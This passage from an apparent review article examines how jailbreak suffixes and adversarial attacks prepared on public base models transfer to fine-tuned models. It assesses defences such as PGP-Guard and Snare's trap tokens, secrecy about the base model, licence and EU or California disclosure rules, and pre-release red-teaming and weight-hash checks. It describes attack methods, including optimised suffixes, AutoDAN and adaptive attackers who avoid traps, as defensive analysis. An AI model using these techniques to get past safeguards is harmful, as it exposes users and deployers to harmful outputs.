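instead of w − ηg. Doubling a weight makes its effective step four times smaller, and halving it makes the step four times larger. Most of the protection therefore probably comes from the scaling, which changes where fine-tuning takes the model. Testing the shuffling and the scaling separately would settle this.

The size of the effect is also surprising. Often, more than 60% of prompts prepared on an unrelated base succeeded against ordinary fine-tuned models, while only 16% to 34% of prompts prepared on the protected models' own base succeeded against them. A disguised copy of the base should resemble it more than a different company's model does. The result needs replication, preferably in a test that includes prompts from unrelated bases.

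Models derived from Llama-2-7B lost little performance. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 28.3% to 29.3%, while the share of valid code fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one programming task and from 100% to 96.1% on another.

Tan and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the method but not the key. This attacker disguised the base model with a random key, fine-tuned it and prepared prompts on the result. The best of ten random keys averaged 29.9% over three base models, compared with about 25% for an attacker who ignored the defence, and each key took about 12 hours of GPU time. A smarter attacker might look for prompts that work under many random keys at once. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that someone with the protected weights could approximate the key, so the defence doesn't suit a model shipped inside an app.

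### Does LoRA itself block attacks from the base?

In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters specifically as a defence, and report that prompts optimised on three base models never worked on the adapted versions. This training may explain why their result seems to contradict the finding that LoRA makes models no safer.

Snare targets attackers who add a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and keep changing it to make a harmful answer more likely. Let ℓ(S) be the model's error in producing the start of that answer when the suffix is S. The attacker wants a low ℓ. Du and colleagues choose 100 rare "trap" tokens and put one into S to make S′. Two of the penalties in their training are

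max(0, ℓ(S′) − ℓ(S) + 0.42) and max(0, 2 − ℓ(S′)).

The first penalty makes the trap look like progress, and the second stops it from leading to success. If ℓ(S) is 2.6 and ℓ(S′) is 2.1, both penalties are zero. Two more penalties make trap tokens attractive to gradient-based searches and make the model give harmless answers that an attacker using such a search might mistake for success.

Du and colleagues' setup closely matches Tan and colleagues' test of ordinary LoRA. Both used rank 8, adapted the same two types of weight matrix, and tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tan and colleagues' attack succeeded on 79% and 82% of requests to the ordinary LoRA versions. That attack was stronger than the one in Du and colleagues' transfer test, but Tan and colleagues also tried the weaker attack on fully fine-tuned versions of the same two models, where it succeeded on 29% and 36% of requests. This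 suggests that Snare's training objective, rather than LoRA, explains the zero success rates in Du and colleagues' test. Including an ordinary adapter in that test could have confirmed this.

Snare was compared with an adapter trained simply to refuse the same harmful requests. Against a different attack, AutoDAN, the refusal adapter reduced the success rate from 29% to 14% on Llama-3-8B but left it unchanged on Qwen2.5-7B. Snare reduced it to zero on both models.

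The zeros also depend on how Du and colleagues count success. They exclude any jailbreak they can trace, which in practice means any prompt containing at least one trap token. For example, they report a success rate of zero for suffixes optimised and tested on the same defended models, although 91 of 300 produced harmful answers, because all 91 contained trap tokens. Prompts prepared on the base model have no particular reason to contain these tokens, so the zeros for transfer are probably close to the true rate, but the paper doesn't give that rate separately.

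Across all five suffix attacks, Snare reduced the success rate from 53% to 8.3% if traced jailbreaks count as successes, and to 1.0% if they don't. The lower figure is fair only if the operator blocks every prompt that contains a trap token. That would also block up to 0.4% of harmless texts on two of the models and 3% to 6% on the third, Vicuna-13B.

Snare needs about 16 megabytes of extra memory and adds almost no delay. Its effect on general ability was mixed. On one set of science questions, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 70.0% to 76.2% for Llama-3-8B.

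Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew some or all of the trap tokens and avoided them, and attackers who searched eight times longer than usual. None succeeded. But these tests used only one attack method on Qwen2.5-7B, and that method had worked only 28% of the time without the defence, compared with 94% for another method. A harder test would let the attacker train several Snare adapters on the public base and optimise prompts against all of them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed a series of published defences with attacks designed for them, which is a reason to distrust a 0% success rate from a limited test.

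Instead of retraining a model, deployers can use a separate filter to check each prompt before the model sees it. In Du and colleagues' comparison, a public filter model called WildGuard cut average attack success to nearly zero, but took 2.3 seconds and about 29 gigabytes of memory. With an older filter, LlamaGuard, average attack success was 26%. However, the attackers weren't trying to fool the filters, and an attacker can download WildGuard as easily as the base model.

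| Defence | Effect on attack success | Main cost | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, faces | chosen label 93% → 31%, any wrong label 100% → 91% | 3 points of accuracy, two hours of training | no |
| Zhou and colleagues, Gen-AF | 75–78% average accuracy under two attacks | attacked copies of the data, two rounds of training | no |
| Tan and colleagues, PGP-Guard | 76% → 26% | up to 4 points on code | guessed random keys |
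| Du and colleagues, Snare | 53% → 8.3%, or 1.0% untraced | up to 4 points on general tests | avoided traps, searched longer |

### Does it help to hide the base model?

Pang and colleagues write that the risk to robots "shrinks considerably" if the developer conceals the ancestor. Their experiments support this. Patches prepared on two other models did less harm than patches prepared on the true ancestor, and patches from one of those models did no more harm than random noise. Jailbreaks depend less on being prepared on the true ancestor, and an attacker who backdoors a download doesn't need to know the ancestor.

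Concealment works only if the attacker can't identify the model some other way. If the attacker identifies it with probability p and otherwise picks a wrong one, the attack succeeds at an average rate of

p · s_right + (1 − p) · s_wrong.

Suppose an attack works 70% of the time when the attacker uses the right base model and 40% with a wrong one. If the attacker picks the right base 80% of the time, roughly what the best method achieved on mostly unmodified models, the average success rate is 64%, so hiding the base lowers it by only six points. If the attack never works with a wrong base, the average is 56%, and hiding the base lowers it by 14 points. An attacker who can try several candidates will do better in both cases.

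The usual objection to relying on secrecy comes from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key. After a leak, a key is much easier to replace than a design. The identity of a base model is more like a design, because changing the model means repeating the fine-tuning and testing. It is also easy to guess, since a choice among 27 candidates contains less than five bits of information. PGP-Guard comes closer to Kerckhoffs's ideal because it has a published method and a secret key, but having many possible keys doesn't prove that an attacker needs the right one.

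Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer deciding whether a product is safe to release should assume the attacker knows which base model it is built on. Hiding the base model is still useful, because it can add some delay and effort for attackers who haven't identified it.

Secrecy also hurts defenders. When researchers find a backdoor or a new jailbreak in a public model, customers can't tell whether their chatbot is affected unless they know what it was built on. Outside testers may test the wrong base model while a determined attacker works out the right one. Developers can avoid some of these problems by sharing details privately with auditors and business customers. But this would still leave out independent researchers and ordinary users, who are often the people who notice problems.

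### What licences and laws require

Some licences require developers to name the model family. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 and later versions requires products and services that contain the model to display "Built with Llama" prominently on a website, in the interface or in the documentation. If developers make a fine-tuned model available, its name must also begin with "Llama". Alibaba's own licence, which covers some Qwen models, requires similar wording in the documentation.

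Many other open-weight models, including most Qwen models, are released under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which require anyone who distributes copies to keep the copyright and licence notices. A bank that runs a chatbot on its own servers distributes no copies, so it usually doesn't have to disclose the base model, but a company that puts the model in a phone app has to include the notices.

The label "Built with Llama" considerably shortens an attacker's list of candidate pretrained models. It doesn't give the version or size, though, and models in the same family may have completely separate starting weights, so the attacker still has some work to do.

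The EU AI Act's main duties to describe training data fall on providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2025, they have had to publish a summary of their training content, and open-source models aren't exempt. A provider who has modified another general-purpose model is also asked to name that model in the official template. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

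Most companies that fine-tune a model fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

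6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations.

If the bank's 50,000 conversations average 500 tokens and it trains on them three times, its fine-tuning takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is less than 1/60,000 of the threshold.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers of these systems must provide technical documentation for regulators, not the public, that explains how they used or modified third-party pretrained systems and describes the training data. The systems must also have suitable protection against poisoned data, tampered pretrained components and adversarial examples. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and the European Parliament and Council backed that date. A chatbot that only answers customers' questions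 would generally not be high-risk. The bank would still have to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, but not which one.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, applies to fine-tuning more directly. It requires developers of generative AI for public use to post a summary of their training data that covers its sources and whether it contains personal information. A company that substantially modifies an existing system also counts as a developer, and the law's definition of modification includes fine-tuning. The law doesn't expressly require the company to name the base model.

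### Decisions for a deployer

The choice of base model affects the risk, since the success of Tan and colleagues' attack varied by up to 26 points from one base to another. Those models are old, so the ranking is of little use now, but the spread is a reason to test several current candidates. A company could attack a quick LoRA version of each candidate instead of fully fine-tuning them all, because the two methods left models about equally vulnerable to this attack. An obscure base would be harder for an attacker to guess, but fewer people would have looked for its faults.

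How much a model is retrained should depend mainly on what the task needs, because full retraining protected image classifiers in only some experiments and can greatly reduce accuracy when training examples are few. For language models, preference training modestly reduced attack success for every base model that Tan and colleagues tested.

What the developer trains on may matter more for privacy. A company should train its chatbot to predict only the answers, not the customers' messages, because of Zhang and colleagues' backdoor attack. Differential privacy adds protection if the data are especially sensitive, but given Feng and Tramèr's results, a developer shouldn't rely on a loose privacy setting when the pretrained model comes from an untrusted source.

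Before release, the company should give its testers the base weights and ask them to prepare attacks as a well-informed outsider would. The testers should also run the same attacks prepared on an unrelated base model, because comparing the results would show how much of the risk is inherited. They should include a plain control, such as a random patch or an unoptimised request. Pang and colleagues suggest keeping a shared collection of attack patches for each pretrained model, so that everyone who builds on that model can use them for testing and training. They haven't tested how well this would work, and the attacks will gradually go out of date.

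The number of tests matters when none of the attacks succeed. If the true success rate were 3%, 100 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). An attack that works once in every 35 or 40 attempts could therefore fail on all 100 test prompts, yet it would be a serious weakness in a chatbot that anyone can query thousands of times.

The company should also download weights from the original publisher and check the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A repackaged copy has a different hash even if nobody has tampered with it, so a developer who needs a smaller version should quantise the official weights instead of downloading a quantised copy from someone else. The malware found on Hugging Face in November 2026 is a reason to inspect chat templates and other attached files as well. None of these checks would reveal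 a backdoor that the original publisher put in the weights, and ordinary accuracy tests might miss it too.

Finally, the company has to decide what to publish. Naming the base model is reasonable for most products that have passed tests by an attacker who knew it, and some licences require at least the family name. A general description of the training data gives away little, because outsiders who can see a model's output probabilities can often work out the topic anyway. There is much more reason to withhold the LoRA adapter, since it contains exactly what fine-tuning changed. Full token probabilities make several of the data-recovery methods possible, so a service whose customers don't need them shouldn't provide them. The exact training settings seem to matter less, at least for attacks on image classifiers, where Arakelyan and colleagues found that knowing the settings didn't help an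 attacker who already had the backbone.
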